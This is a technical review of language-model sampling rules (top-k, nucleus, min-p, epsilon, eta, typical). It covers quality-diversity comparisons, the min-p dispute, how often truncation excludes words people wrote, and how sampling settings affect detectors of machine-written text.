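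### Comparing the rules at equal diversity

A sampler can usually gain quality by giving up diversity, so comparing two sampling rules at one setting each doesn't separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the setting. In 2020, two groups addressed this by testing each rule at many settings and comparing quality at equal diversity.

In *A Systematic Characterization of Sampling Algorithms for Open-ended Language Generation*, Nadeem, He and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 separately on news articles and Wikipedia text. They gave each version the first ten tokens of a held-out text and kept completions of 40 to 50 tokens. A pool of 602 crowdworkers rated, from 0 to 5, how likely each news completion was to appear in a news article. To measure diversity, the researchers generated 50,000 samples per setting and computed the entropy of the short word sequences in them.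 At equal diversity, top-k, nucleus and temperature sampling got similar ratings. An automatic comparison based on BLEU gave the same result. Combining temperature with top-k sampling also brought no gain, as k = 500 at T = 0.8 performed almost the same as k = 30 alone.

In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) compared four sampling methods at five settings each, using the same size of GPT-2 as Holtzman and colleagues. They generated continuations of exactly 30 tokens from 48 prompts of 20 words. Raters who had passed a qualification test scored nearly 10,000 samples, which gave more than 38,000 paired comparisons. The researchers measured diversity as the entropy of the sampler's distribution over whole continuations. At equal entropy, the truncation rules and temperature sampling produced text of similar quality over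 a wide range. Their quality differed only at low entropy, where nucleus sampling did best, followed by top-k sampling and then temperature sampling. Plain sampling had the highest entropy and the lowest ratings.

Most of the disagreement arises because the 2019 comparison used settings that differed in diversity. Top-k sampling with k = 40 had a self-BLEU of .39 and nucleus sampling with p = .95 had .32, so nucleus sampling produced more varied text. At k = 640, top-k sampling also had a self-BLEU of .32, and the gap between the two methods in the combined score fell from .78 to .03. Holtzman and colleagues' figures are therefore consistent with the finding that the two methods perform about equally when their diversity is equal.

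Text length may explain some of the remaining difference in results. If a large k allowed a token that ruins the text once in 200 draws, 14 per cent of 30-token continuations would contain one, compared with 63 per cent of 200-token passages. Experiments on short continuations are therefore a weak test of Holtzman and colleagues' objection to a large k. Nadeem and colleagues also used a smaller model, which may be why they did not find that nucleus sampling did better at low diversity.

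Zhang and colleagues also found that ratings rose with a text's probability under the model, up to a log-probability of about −58 for the whole continuation, and then fell as the text became repetitive. They built a sampler that favours probable whole texts and discards those above this log-probability. It did worse than every step-by-step method. Conditioning on allowed texts did similarly badly in Gareev and colleagues' later experiments.

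Nadeem and colleagues proved that three successful rules, top-k, nucleus and low-temperature sampling, share three properties. All three lower the entropy of the distribution, keep the tokens in the same order, and preserve the relative gaps between the log-probabilities of the kept tokens. To test whether these properties matter, the researchers built rules that break them. One adjusted the temperature at each position to reach a fixed entropy. This flattens peaked distributions, and the resulting text lacked basic language structure. A version that could only sharpen the distribution did as well as the standard rules. Adding random noise to the probabilities of the top k tokens also made the text worse.

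Breaking the order of the token probabilities did not reduce quality, however. The "random mask" rule always keeps the most probable token and deletes each of the others at random with a fixed probability (.75 in one setting). Its text was on a par with that of the standard rules in both automatic and human evaluation. When the rule could also delete the most probable token, quality dropped sharply. Text quality in these tests therefore depended on keeping the top token and not flattening the distribution, rather than on which of the other tokens were kept.

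### Plausible samples and missing tokens

In *On the Efficacy of Sampling Adapters*, Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) ask why truncation improves text even though it makes a model worse by the usual measure, the probability it gives to human writing. They answer with two measures that compare the model with human writing in opposite directions.

Reverse cross-entropy is the average of −ln P*(x) over tokens drawn from the sampler, where P* is a reference distribution that stands in for the true one. It is low when the sampler draws only tokens that are likely under the reference, which corresponds to precision. Forward cross-entropy is the average of −ln Q(x) over tokens drawn from the reference, where Q is the sampler's distribution. It is high when the sampler gives too little probability to tokens that occur, which corresponds to recall, and it is infinite if the sampler excludes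 any of them. To get finite numbers, Meister and colleagues added 0.000001 to every probability and rescaled, so −ln Q(x) is about 13.8 nats for each excluded token.

The table shows both measures for the running example after "She opened the", with the invented true distribution as the reference. Lower is better for both.

| Sampler | Reverse cross-entropy (precision) | Forward cross-entropy (recall), smoothed |
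|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1.95 | 2.10 |
| Nucleus, p = .9 | 1.93 | 4.59 |
| Top-k, k = 3 | 1.70 | 7.18 |
| Greedy, always "door" | 1.39 | 10.36 |

Tightening the cut always improves precision and worsens recall. Greedy decoding has the best possible precision score, because choosing the most likely token under the reference every time minimises reverse cross-entropy.

Meister and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. They applied temperature, top-k, nucleus, eta and locally typical sampling to two sizes of GPT-2 and to GPT-Neo, each at a wide range of settings. The reference was either the test text or GPT-J, which has about 50 times as many parameters as the smallest models tested. Settings that changed the distribution more generally had better reverse cross-entropy and worse forward cross-entropy. They also generated 1,000 longer texts per setting and scored them with MAUVE,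 which measures the similarity between two collections of texts. The best MAUVE scores came from intermediate settings, not from those with the best precision.

Which measure best predicts MAUVE depends on the reference. With GPT-J as the reference, the reverse KL divergence, which is the reverse cross-entropy minus the sampler's entropy, had rank correlations with MAUVE of −.73 to −.80. With the test text as the reference, its correlations were −.25 to −.50, and the smoothed forward measure correlated more strongly, at −.42 to −.61. Meister and colleagues emphasize precision, but the support for it is strongest when another language model is used to judge which tokens are plausible. They used no human raters because rating so many settings would have cost too much.

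They argue that the trade is worth accepting because a single bad output can leave a lasting bad impression on a user, while the user may not notice that the model never produces a particular sentence. This is reasonable for a chatbot, but the argument is weaker for someone who needs a specific answer or thousands of different texts.

### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues claimed that min-p sampling improves both quality and diversity, especially at high temperatures, instead of trading one for the other. Their paper was an oral presentation at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The table shows part of their main benchmark results, as the percentage of questions Mistral 7B answered correctly. Nucleus sampling used p = .9, and min-p used b = .05 or .1.

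| Temperature | GPQA, plain | GPQA, nucleus | GPQA, min-p | GSM8K, plain | GSM8K, nucleus | GSM8K, min-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 27.23 | 29.02 | 29.18 | 29.56 | 36.09 | 35.18 |
| 1.0 | 22.77 | 25.00 | 25.89 | 17.51 | 27.67 | 30.86 |
| 1.5 | 25.22 | 24.78 | 28.13 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 18.42 |
| 2.0 | 5.80 | 6.47 | 26.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6.21 |
| 3.0 | 0.89 | 0.46 | 24.55 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

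GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, so guessing scores about 25 per cent. Most scores are close to that, and min-p's large lead at temperatures 2 and 3 shows mainly that the model still produced readable answers. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, min-p has a real advantage at temperature 1.5, scoring 18 per cent against less than 1. But every method did best at 0.7, where nucleus sampling was slightly ahead. The standard errors are 1 to 1.5 points, so the differences between min-p and nucleus sampling at 0.7 could be due to chance.

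Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) re-examined this evidence in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* and concluded that it doesn't support the claims. Nguyen and colleagues had also asked people to score the quality and diversity of stories from each sampler. According to the critics, the original paper left out the scores for plain sampling, a third of all those collected, and reported a single test that pooled all settings, including nucleus sampling with p = .1, which is close to greedy decoding.

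Schaeffer and colleagues ran separate one-sided tests on the high-diversity setting, which Nguyen and colleagues had told them to focus on. Each p-value in the table is the probability that min-p would lead by at least the observed margin if it were no better than the other sampler.

| Comparison | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, min-p over plain sampling | .370 | .260 | .001 |
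| Quality, min-p over nucleus | .023 | .121 | .025 |
| Diversity, min-p over plain sampling | .378 | .034 | .201 |
| Diversity, min-p over nucleus | .006 | .078 | .195 |

Five of the twelve p-values are below .05. But twelve independent tests would produce at least one p-value below .05 46 per cent of the time even if min-p were no better than the others. The usual (Bonferroni) correction divides .05 by the number of tests, giving a threshold of .0042, and only the p-value for min-p's lead over plain sampling on quality at temperature 3 is below it. This correction is strict, and the data lean towards min-p, but they don't show the consistent superiority that the paper claimed.

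For GSM8K, Schaeffer and colleagues ran nine models, each in its original and its instruction-tuned version, at 31 temperatures from 0 to 3. They tried six settings each for top-k, nucleus and min-p sampling. To give every rule the same amount of tuning, they drew N configurations at random for each, took the best score, and averaged over 150 repetitions. In a blog post, Schaeffer (2025) reports that the choice of sampling rule made little difference for 15 of the 18 models and that nucleus sampling did better for the other three. After Nguyen and colleagues objected to the prompt format, Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the runs with the standard format. The results were nearly identical, except that min-p now scored higher for two instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models.

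Nguyen and colleagues responded with a new human study that used complete stories instead of short paragraphs, raised p for nucleus sampling in the low-diversity setting, and applied temperature before truncation instead of after it. When truncation comes first, min-p keeps the same tokens at every temperature, so the first study could not test min-p's main claimed advantage, a threshold that adapts to a flattened distribution. Schaeffer and colleagues interpret the new data as showing that min-p leads only in conditions where all the samplers score worse than they do at temperature 1. Nguyen and colleagues also added the missing scores to their paper and withdrew a claim that 54,000 GitHub repositories used min-p. This chronology comes from the critics.

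The dispute centers on whether to compare samplers at fixed temperatures. The current version of the min-p paper defends doing so because users commonly pick a temperature and keep it. Min-p can be the better choice for someone who keeps the temperature at 2, but someone who can tune both the temperature and the truncation threshold can do as well with nucleus sampling at a lower temperature. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the data weakly suggest min-p helps at high temperatures. The case for min-p therefore needs evidence that high temperatures themselves improve the output, for example by making stories more varied at the same quality, and the human studies have not shown this.

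### Temperature 1 and recent models

Two studies from 2026 distinguish ordinary temperatures from extreme ones. *Min-k Sampling* introduced a rule that cuts at the steepest relative drop in the logits and compared it with six established rules on reasoning and writing tasks. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K's 1,319 problems that each of two instruction-tuned models answered correctly.

| Rule | Llama 3 8B, T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 3 | Qwen3 4B, T = 1 | T = 3 | T = 5 |
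|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 20 | 75.44 | 54.13 | 9.86 | 93.33 | 92.49 | 79.08 |
| Nucleus, p = .9 | 76.27 | 46.63 | 2.50 | 92.80 | 91.74 | 56.25 |
| Min-p, b = .1 | 75.36 | 62.70 | 28.81 | 93.18 | 91.74 | 85.14 |
| Top-nσ, n = 1 | 75.44 | 73.69 | 72.55 | 93.40 | 92.87 | 92.72 |
| Min-k | 77.39 | 76.65 | 76.02 | 93.63 | 92.65 | 93.56 |

At temperature 1, the five rules score within about two points of each other on Llama 3 8B, and each score has a standard error of about 1.2 points. The rules differ clearly only at higher temperatures, and how high depends heavily on the model. At temperature 3, nucleus sampling scores 2.5 per cent on Llama 3 8B but 92 per cent on Qwen3 4B.

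In the writing test, another language model compared each text with one from greedy decoding, using 500 prompts. For Llama 3 8B at temperature 1, nucleus sampling won 49.6 per cent of the comparisons, min-p 53.4 per cent and min-k 58.6 per cent. At temperature 3, nucleus sampling won none and min-k won 53.6 per cent. Four human raters also compared 200 pairs of texts from min-k and top-nσ sampling. They preferred min-k 75 times and top-nσ 67 times, with 58 ties, which is not a significant difference. None of these comparisons includes plain sampling, so they don't show whether truncation improves on it.

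La Rosa made that comparison in September 2026 with thirteen open-weight models of 1.7 to 12 billion parameters, including two 2026 releases, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 4 E4B. The models answered 50 problems from GSM8K and 50 from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with ten options per question, at temperatures 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. La Rosa also tested ten of the models with top-k (k = 40), nucleus (p = .95), min-p and top-nσ sampling.

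Under plain sampling, six of the thirteen models lost between 17 and 38 points on MMLU-Pro as the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3. The other seven lost at most 10. Most of the loss came from outputs that ran to the token limit or never stated an answer, while the share of wrong answers didn't rise. Newer models were not reliably more robust, since Qwen3.5 9B was among the six. Post-training made a difference, as Hermes 3 8B lost half as many points as Llama 3.1 8B, which is built on the same base model.

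The table shows how much truncation gained over plain sampling, in percentage points. The upper limit is a 95 per cent confidence bound on the largest gain in each group.

| Models | Temperature | Comparisons | Largest gain | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six that kept their accuracy | 0.7 and 1.0 | 96 | 3.3 | 9.0 |
| The same six | 1.3 | 48 | 9.0 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7 and 1.0 | 16 | 11.2 | 16.8 |
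| Three others that collapsed | 0.7 and 1.0 | 48 | 8.0 | 18.0 |
| The same three | 1.3 | 24 | 21.3 | 32.7 |

On the models whose accuracy collapsed, the best truncation rule restored accuracy at temperature 1.3 to within six points of its level at 0.7. La Rosa concludes that truncation recovers accuracy lost to a high temperature and adds nothing where accuracy has not dropped. At temperature 1, twelve of the thirteen models had kept their accuracy. The exception, Llama 3.1 8B, had lost 8 points on MMLU-Pro, and min-p and top-nσ sampling each raised its score there by about 11 points.

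For most current open models at temperature 1, truncation has little effect on tasks with a checkable answer. It could still add several points, because the margins of error are wide with 50 questions per task. The finding also doesn't hold for every model. Nguyen and colleagues found that nucleus sampling beat plain sampling by 10 points on GSM8K for Mistral 7B at temperature 1. La Rosa tested no large commercial models and ran the models with their step-by-step "thinking" mode off. In a small check with it on, Qwen3 8B lost 10 points between temperatures 0.7 and 1.3.

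The evidence on stories and other open-ended text is thinner. The best comes from Nguyen and colleagues' first human study, in which min-p had no significant lead over plain sampling at temperature 1 on either quality or diversity. More participants also chose plain sampling as their favourite than chose min-p. The results have probably changed since GPT-2 because recent models give more of their probability to a few tokens. Roush and colleagues measured a median nucleus of two tokens at temperature 1, so truncation has little to remove at most positions.

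### What the samples cannot show

All these ratings and test scores are for text that a sampler produced, so excluding a token affects them only if its absence makes the text worse. Holtzman and colleagues' raters read at most 200 passages of 200 tokens per method, or 40,000 tokens. A name that people write once in 100,000 tokens would appear 0.4 times on average in a sample of that size, so its absence wouldn't show that the sampler had excluded it.

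Diversity measures have the same limitation. Researchers compute self-BLEU and the entropy of word sequences from generated passages alone, so both would barely change if every story used "David" in place of "Avery".

Nadeem and colleagues' random mask shows that raters can score text highly even when coverage is low. Suppose the most probable token is the true one at 40 per cent of positions. A rule that always keeps that token and deletes three-quarters of the others at random has a coverage of .40 + .60 × .25 = .55. Raters scored the random mask's text as highly as text from the standard rules. The random mask can keep a token at the next position after deleting it at this one, whereas top-k and nucleus sampling exclude the same tokens whenever the same context recurs.

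Excluding a token can lower a model's score on an accuracy test, but the test can't distinguish the resulting errors from others. If every correct answer requires an excluded token, the model's answer is marked wrong, just as it would be after an unlucky draw. The difference matters only to a user who generates many answers and keeps the best, a use that La Rosa does not study.

The excluded tokens directly affected two of these experiments, when Holtzman and colleagues first computed the combined score and when Meister and colleagues computed the forward cross-entropy. Both calculations started from human-written text, and both groups had to give the excluded tokens some probability again to get a usable number.

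## How often the cut removes words that people wrote

Generated text doesn't show which words the sampler was unable to produce, so they have to be counted in human writing. Garcés Arias and colleagues did this with five open models: GPT2-XL, Qwen2 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Falcon2 11B. They used at most 256 tokens from each of 5,261 English texts (1,947 pieces of fiction, 2,000 news reports and 1,314 Wikipedia articles).

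### Counting the tokens out of reach

The model reads a human text and computes a next-token distribution at each position from the writer's preceding words. The researchers then check whether the cut would have removed the token the writer used next. The model generates nothing, so if the cut would have removed a novelist's "umbrella" after "She opened the", the model still computes the next distribution from "She opened the umbrella".

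The five models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers computed each model's exclusion rate on its own tokens and averaged the five rates. The table shows the percentage of tokens in human-written text that each cut excludes.

| Setting | Fiction | News | Wikipedia | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 49.5 | 47.8 | 51.3 | 49.5 |
| k = 10 | 18.1 | 15.7 | 20.4 | 18.1 |
| k = 50 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 8.1 |
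| k = 100 | 5.4 | 4.3 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| p = .6 | 28.1 | 28.5 | 29.6 | 28.7 |
| p = .9 | 7.4 | 8.7 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| p = .95 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| p = .99 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

With k = 1 (greedy decoding), the models' top choice matched the writer's token about half the time. With k = 50 or p = .9, truncation removed about one in twelve of the tokens people wrote, and at that rate the sampler could reproduce few long passages word for word. The share of words removed is probably somewhat higher, because a word can take several tokens and the sampler needs all of them.

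The researchers give three figures for p = .9. The first, the 8.0 per cent in the table, has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 7.4 to 8.8. The second, 8.8 per cent, is the average from a separate analysis of the same five models, which they ran to compare nucleus sampling with other rules. That analysis used each text's opening as context and gave every tied token the lowest rank in its group, but they don't say how much of the difference either choice explains. The third, 9.2 per cent, is the rate for each of GPT2-XL and Qwen2 7B, which they used in a later experiment. Falcon2 11B had a rate of 10.1 per cent, so the models differ from one another by more than the two averages do.

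Each exclusion is a word out of reach, and the text might have been just as good without it.

The rates may be higher for text that is new to the models. The fiction and Wikipedia collections are probably in the models' training data, and a model tends to give higher probabilities to text it has already seen. To check this, the researchers scored a WikiNews report on events of January 2026, after all the models had been trained. At k = 10, the cut excluded 24.6 per cent of its tokens for GPT2-XL and 14.8 per cent for Qwen2 7B, compared with a five-model average of 15.7 per cent for news. This suggests that exclusion isn't confined to text from any particular period, but one passage can't show how much earlier exposure lowers the rates. The five models also date from 2019 to 2024 and none was trained to follow instructions, so the rates for current chat models could be quite different.

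### Where the writers' tokens rank

The next table shows how far down the model's list the writer's token was, as a percentage of positions.

| Rank of the writer's token | Fiction | News | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 75.0 | 77.5 | 72.6 |
| 6 to 10 | 6.9 | 6.8 | 7.0 |
| 11 to 50 | 10.1 | 9.2 | 10.5 |
| 51 to 100 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| Above 100 | 5.4 | 4.3 | 7.0 |
| Median rank | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
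| Mean rank | 75.5 | 50.5 | 155.0 |

The medians aren't whole numbers because each is an average over five models. The means are far higher because a few tokens rank extremely low. In the Wikipedia texts, the tokens in the first 100 places can contribute at most about 11 to the mean of 155, so the remaining 7 per cent must have an average rank of at least about 2,000. Top-k sampling would need a k in the thousands to include tokens that far down, which would admit thousands of unsuitable tokens at most other positions.

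The cut would exclude some words that people wrote even if the model were accurate, because a position can have more acceptable tokens than the cut keeps. Garcés Arias and colleagues can't separate this effect from model error, because they see only the word the writer chose at each position.

### Floors compared with fixed shares

The separate analysis also covered epsilon-sampling and eta-sampling, which remove tokens whose probability falls below a threshold, and locally typical sampling, which keeps tokens whose information content is near the average. The table gives averages over the five models.

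| Rule | Exclusion rate, per cent | Tokens kept, on average | Model probability discarded, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 10 | 18.8 | 10 | 18 |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 8.1 | 50 | 8 |
| Nucleus, p = .9 | 8.8 | 86 | 8 |
| Nucleus, p = .95 | 4.7 | 211 | 4 |
| Epsilon, ε = .0009 | 6.7 | 44 | 6 |
| Epsilon, ε = .0003 | 4.2 | 91 | 4 |
| Eta, ε = .002 | 6.8 | 66 | 6 |
| Eta, ε = .0009 | 5.3 | 89 | 5 |
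| Typical, τ = .2 | 54.9 | 8 | 54 |
| Typical, τ = .9 | 8.8 | 91 | 8 |
| Typical, τ = .95 | 4.7 | 212 | 4 |

Epsilon-sampling with a floor of .0009 excludes fewer of the writers' tokens than the p = .9 nucleus, while keeping about half as many tokens. In each of the five models, both floor rules had a setting that kept fewer tokens than the nucleus and excluded 23 to 38 per cent fewer of the writers' tokens.

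Epsilon-sampling's advantage over nucleus sampling is mostly that it keeps fewer tokens. Garcés Arias and colleagues compare the exclusion rate of 8.8 per cent for the p = .9 nucleus with 4.2 per cent for the lowest epsilon floor. They describe the retained mass as comparable, but the nucleus discards twice as much probability. The p = .95 nucleus is a closer comparison because it discards 4 per cent of the probability, as the epsilon floor does. Its exclusion rate is 4.7 per cent, but it keeps 211 tokens on average, while epsilon-sampling keeps 91.

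They explain the result by the floor widening the set where the distribution is flat. This fits the comparison with top-k sampling, whose set never widens. But in flat contexts the nucleus widens even more than the floor's set does, so the floor's advantage over nucleus sampling must come from contexts where the distribution is peaked.

Suppose that a model's probabilities are exactly right and that 99 positions in 100 are like "The capital of France is", where "Paris" has a probability of .93 and seven other tokens share the rest equally. At the remaining position, 10,000 tokens are equally likely. The p = .9 nucleus keeps only "Paris" at the peaked positions and 9,000 tokens at the flat one, so it keeps 91 tokens on average and excludes 7.0 per cent of true tokens. Epsilon-sampling with a floor of .0009 keeps all eight tokens at the peaked positions. At the flat position no token passes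 the floor, so it falls back on a single token. It keeps 8 tokens on average and excludes 1.0 per cent of true tokens.

In this case the floor rule has a much lower average exclusion rate, but it excludes the true token almost every time at the flat position, and the average doesn't show this failure. Eta-sampling would keep all 10,000 tokens at that position. This probably explains why, in the measurements, it keeps twice as many tokens as epsilon-sampling with the same ε of .0009 and excludes fewer of the writers' tokens.

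Typical sampling did no better than nucleus sampling. When the two rules discard the same amount of probability, the shares of writers' tokens they exclude are within 0.1 percentage points of each other in every model. With τ = 0.2, typical sampling excludes more than half of the writers' tokens, partly because it can drop the most probable token, which is the token the writer chose at about half of all positions.

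Every setting in the table has an exclusion rate of at least 4 per cent. Lower floors would exclude less, and removing the cut would exclude nothing, but both would allow more of the tail to be sampled. Garcés Arias and colleagues suggest that the underlying problem is using probability alone, which can't separate a rare word that fits from one that doesn't.

### Which words the cut removes

The researchers also sorted the tokens by part of speech, using the three smallest GPT-2 models (124 to 774 million parameters) and 200 texts of each kind. A tagging program labelled every word. They counted nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs, proper nouns and numerals as content words, and grammatical words such as articles, prepositions, pronouns, conjunctions and auxiliary verbs as function words.

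| Tokens belonging to | Excluded at k = 10, per cent | Excluded at k = 50, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Content words | 42.4 | 24.4 |
| Function words | 12.0 | 2.7 |

Raising k from 10 to 50 brings back more than three-quarters of the function words excluded at k = 10, but only about two-fifths of the content words. English has a few hundred function words, and grammar usually allows only some of them at a given point, so 50 tokens cover most of the candidates, while a noun or verb may be one of thousands.

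At k = 10, the cut removed adverbs (54.5 per cent), verbs (52.5) and adjectives (52.2) most often. It removed proper nouns (35.4) and nouns (35.2) less often. One likely reason for the lower rate for names is that the researchers counted tokens instead of whole words. A long name takes several tokens, and although the first is hard to guess, the rest are easy to predict once it has appeared. Names also recur within a text, which makes later mentions easier to predict.

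The rates were lower for larger models. For content words in fiction, they were 55.5, 50.3 and 48.9 per cent for the small, medium and large models. The ratio of the content-word rate to the function-word rate varied much less, from 3.3 to 3.8 across all nine combinations of model and kind of text. The researchers left out tokens that covered more than one word. Counting all of these tokens as excluded function words would reduce the overall ratio only from 3.5 to 3.1.

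The analysis doesn't control for how common each word is. Content words are usually rarer than function words, so the cut may remove them simply because they are rare. Either way, the cut mostly removes words that carry a text's subject matter, which affects someone who needs a specific fact or image more than someone who wants a fluent paragraph.

### The match with the discarded probability

For every rule in the table above, the exclusion rate is close to the share of probability that the rule discards. The p = .9 nucleus discards 8 per cent on average and excludes 8.8 per cent of the writers' tokens. Typical sampling with τ = .2 discards 54 per cent and excludes 54.9 per cent. A fully calibrated model would produce this pattern, since its average coverage equals its average retained mass.

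The exclusion rate is higher than the discarded share in every row, but by less than a percentage point, and the published shares are rounded to whole percentages. On these texts, the p = .9 nucleus contains the writer's token about 91 per cent of the time, slightly more than the nominal 90. The models may have been trained on these texts, which could explain some of the agreement. Ravfogel and colleagues reached a less favourable result with other models, which the next section describes.

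The agreement holds on average over all positions, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. Garcés Arias and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement doesn't show that the model is calibrated or rule out model error.

Checking a single context requires many people's guesses at the next word. In *Predict the Next Word*, Ilia and Aziz (2024) used 55 short passages in which about 40 people had guessed the next word at each of 2,687 points. They estimated GPT-2 Small's probabilities for whole words by drawing 1,000 words from the model at each point, then compared those probabilities with the distribution of people's guesses.

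The usual test of calibration checks a model's top prediction against the word in the original passage, and GPT-2 did well on it, with an average error of only .02. But the total variation distance between GPT-2's distribution and the people's answers averaged .64, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two halves of the same group of people were .42 apart, which reflects small samples and ordinary disagreement. Ilia and Aziz estimated that about 60 per cent of GPT-2's distributions would have to be replaced with human ones to bring its distances down to the human level. The mismatch was worst where people's answers varied most. The distance was .61 for BLOOM, a much larger model with 176 billion parameters, and .76 for ChatGPT.

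Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, compared models' predictions with people's completions of 3,085 sentence openings, such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a". At least 100 people completed each opening. The best-fitting model, a version of Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters, gave a probability of only about .25 to words that three out of four people supplied. Its probabilities were about right for words that nearly everyone or almost nobody supplied, and too low in between. Larger Pythia models ranked the answers more like people did, but models of every size gave people's answers too little probability.

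These two studies are only indirectly relevant to coverage. A token with a probability of .25 ranks fourth at worst, and the tokens above it total at most .75, so neither k = 10 nor p = .9 would remove it. An error of this kind changes how often the sampler picks a word, but the sampler can still pick it.

Guessing the next word is also a different task from writing it. By the same calibration test, the human guesses in Ilia and Aziz's data had an error of .14 against the original words, seven times GPT-2's, so part of the difference between a model and the guessers may come from how people guess. The studies show that agreement can be good on average despite large differences in single contexts, but they don't measure a nucleus's coverage in those contexts.

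### Detection as a second sign

If a sampler can't produce some of the words people use, a program should be able to tell its text from human text. Garcés Arias and colleagues tested this on 1,862,394 generated texts. Six open models each continued all 5,261 prompts under 59 settings of five decoding methods, including top-k, nucleus and beam search.

They trained simple classifiers on two numbers per text, predictability and diversity. Predictability is the average log-probability of the text's tokens under a separate model, OPT-2.7B. Diversity is based on the share of two-, three- and four-token sequences in the text that don't repeat earlier ones. The classifiers' average AUC was about .97. AUC is the chance that a classifier gives a random machine text a higher machine score than a random human text, so .5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

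Text generated with looser nucleus settings was harder to detect, with the AUC falling from .978 at p = .6 to .935 at p = .95. For top-k sampling, the AUC fell from .988 at k = 1 to .924 at k = 15, but rose to .955 at k = 50, even though k = 50 excludes far fewer of the writers' tokens. The generation software's defaults could add a further cut, so these results may not reflect the listed settings alone.

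Human and machine text differed in much the same way across models. A classifier trained only on GPT2-XL's output reached an average AUC of .949 on five newer models, almost the same as classifiers trained on each of those models. This suggests that the generators have something in common, possibly truncation. Repetition is another candidate, since several of the decoding methods used cause it.

A more direct test applied each rule separately. GPT2-XL and Qwen2 7B continued every prompt under each of four floor settings, typical sampling, and nucleus sampling with p = .9. If missing tokens make text detectable, settings with lower exclusion rates should have lower AUCs. The table shows the change in AUC from the nucleus baseline for a random forest classifier and a logistic regression classifier.

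| Rule | GPT2-XL exclusion, per cent | Forest | Logistic | Qwen2 7B exclusion, per cent | Forest | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon, .0003 | 6.1 | +.011 | −.105 | 4.1 | −.139 | −.163 |
| Eta, .0009 | 7.0 | −.030 | −.061 | 5.3 | −.113 | −.103 |
| Epsilon, .0009 | 9.7 | +.075 | +.078 | 6.5 | −.066 | −.051 |
| Eta, .002 | 8.9 | +.028 | +.026 | 6.9 | −.046 | −.039 |
| Typical, τ = .9 | 9.2 | −.006 | −.006 | 9.2 | −.002 | −.003 |
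| Nucleus, p = .9 | 9.2 | 0 | 0 | 9.2 | 0 | 0 |

The prediction held at every setting for Qwen2 7B but only in part for GPT2-XL. The lowest epsilon floor cut the exclusion rate by a third, yet the text became slightly easier for the forest to detect and much harder for the logistic regression. Eta-sampling with ε = .002 excluded slightly less than the nucleus, but both classifiers detected its text more easily.

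Even the clean result for Qwen2 7B has another possible explanation. A rule that excludes fewer tokens draws from the tail more often, which makes the text less predictable whether or not a person would have used the extra words. Predictability is one of the classifiers' two inputs. The researchers didn't ask people to rate the texts from the floor rules, so texts that were harder to detect could also have been worse. In an earlier set of 300 human ratings, the estimated probability that a text was machine-written was almost uncorrelated with its quality (.097).

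### Sampling settings and detectors

Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019) studied the link between truncation and detection in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*. They generated about 250,000 texts with GPT-2 Large under each of three settings. For each setting, they trained a classifier built on the language model BERT to tell the generated texts from web pages. They also asked university students, after some practice on examples, to judge passages of the same length, 192 tokens. The table shows the percentage of correct judgements.

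| Setting | BERT classifier | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 40 | 88 | 64 |
| Nucleus, p = .96 | 81 | 77 |
| Plain sampling | 79 | 71 |

Top-k text was the hardest for people to recognise as machine-written and the easiest for the classifier. The student figures are rough, because each rests on fewer than 90 judgements of machine text. Ippolito and colleagues attribute the pattern to people noticing nonsensical words, which the cut prevents, but not the overuse of ordinary words, which a classifier trained on hundreds of thousands of texts detects. They found direct evidence of this overuse in the first word that each sampler generated. Under top-k sampling, the 500 most common tokens made up about 80 per cent of these first words, while in human text and under the other two samplers it took at least 1,100 tokens to reach the same share.

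Each setting also produced its own patterns in the text. A classifier trained on top-k texts was right only 44 per cent of the time on plain samples, worse than guessing.

Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (*How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, 2025) repeated the comparison with a newer model, Llama 3.2 3B, and 37 settings. They took 2,000 human texts from eleven domains and generated a counterpart of each under every setting. One of their detectors, Binoculars, needs no training on examples. It measures how surprising a text is to a language model and divides this by the surprise expected from the predictions of two related models. A low result suggests that a machine wrote the text. The last column of the table measures variety of vocabulary as the average number of words it takes for the share of distinct words to fall below 72 per cent.

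| Setting | Binoculars AUC | Length of varied runs |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | – | 94.6 |
| Top-k, k = 10 | .992 | 51.0 |
| Top-k, k = 50 | .954 | 75.7 |
| Top-k, k = 1,000 | .636 | 102.5 |
| Nucleus, p = .8 | .993 | 51.1 |
| Nucleus, p = .9 | .973 | 69.8 |
| Eta, ε = .001 | .936 | 80.5 |
| Eta, ε = .0001 | .767 | 93.5 |
| Temperature 1.1, no cut | .020 | 684.8 |

Tighter cuts produce a narrower vocabulary than people use, and the detector does best on them. At ε = .0001, eta-sampling comes close to human variety and the AUC drops to .767, as one would expect if the absence of the excluded words helped the detector. The bottom row shows that the detector responds to surprise in general. At a temperature of 1.1, the text is more surprising than human writing, so Binoculars ranks nearly every pair in the wrong order. Dubois and colleagues note that a second threshold for very high scores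 would fix this.

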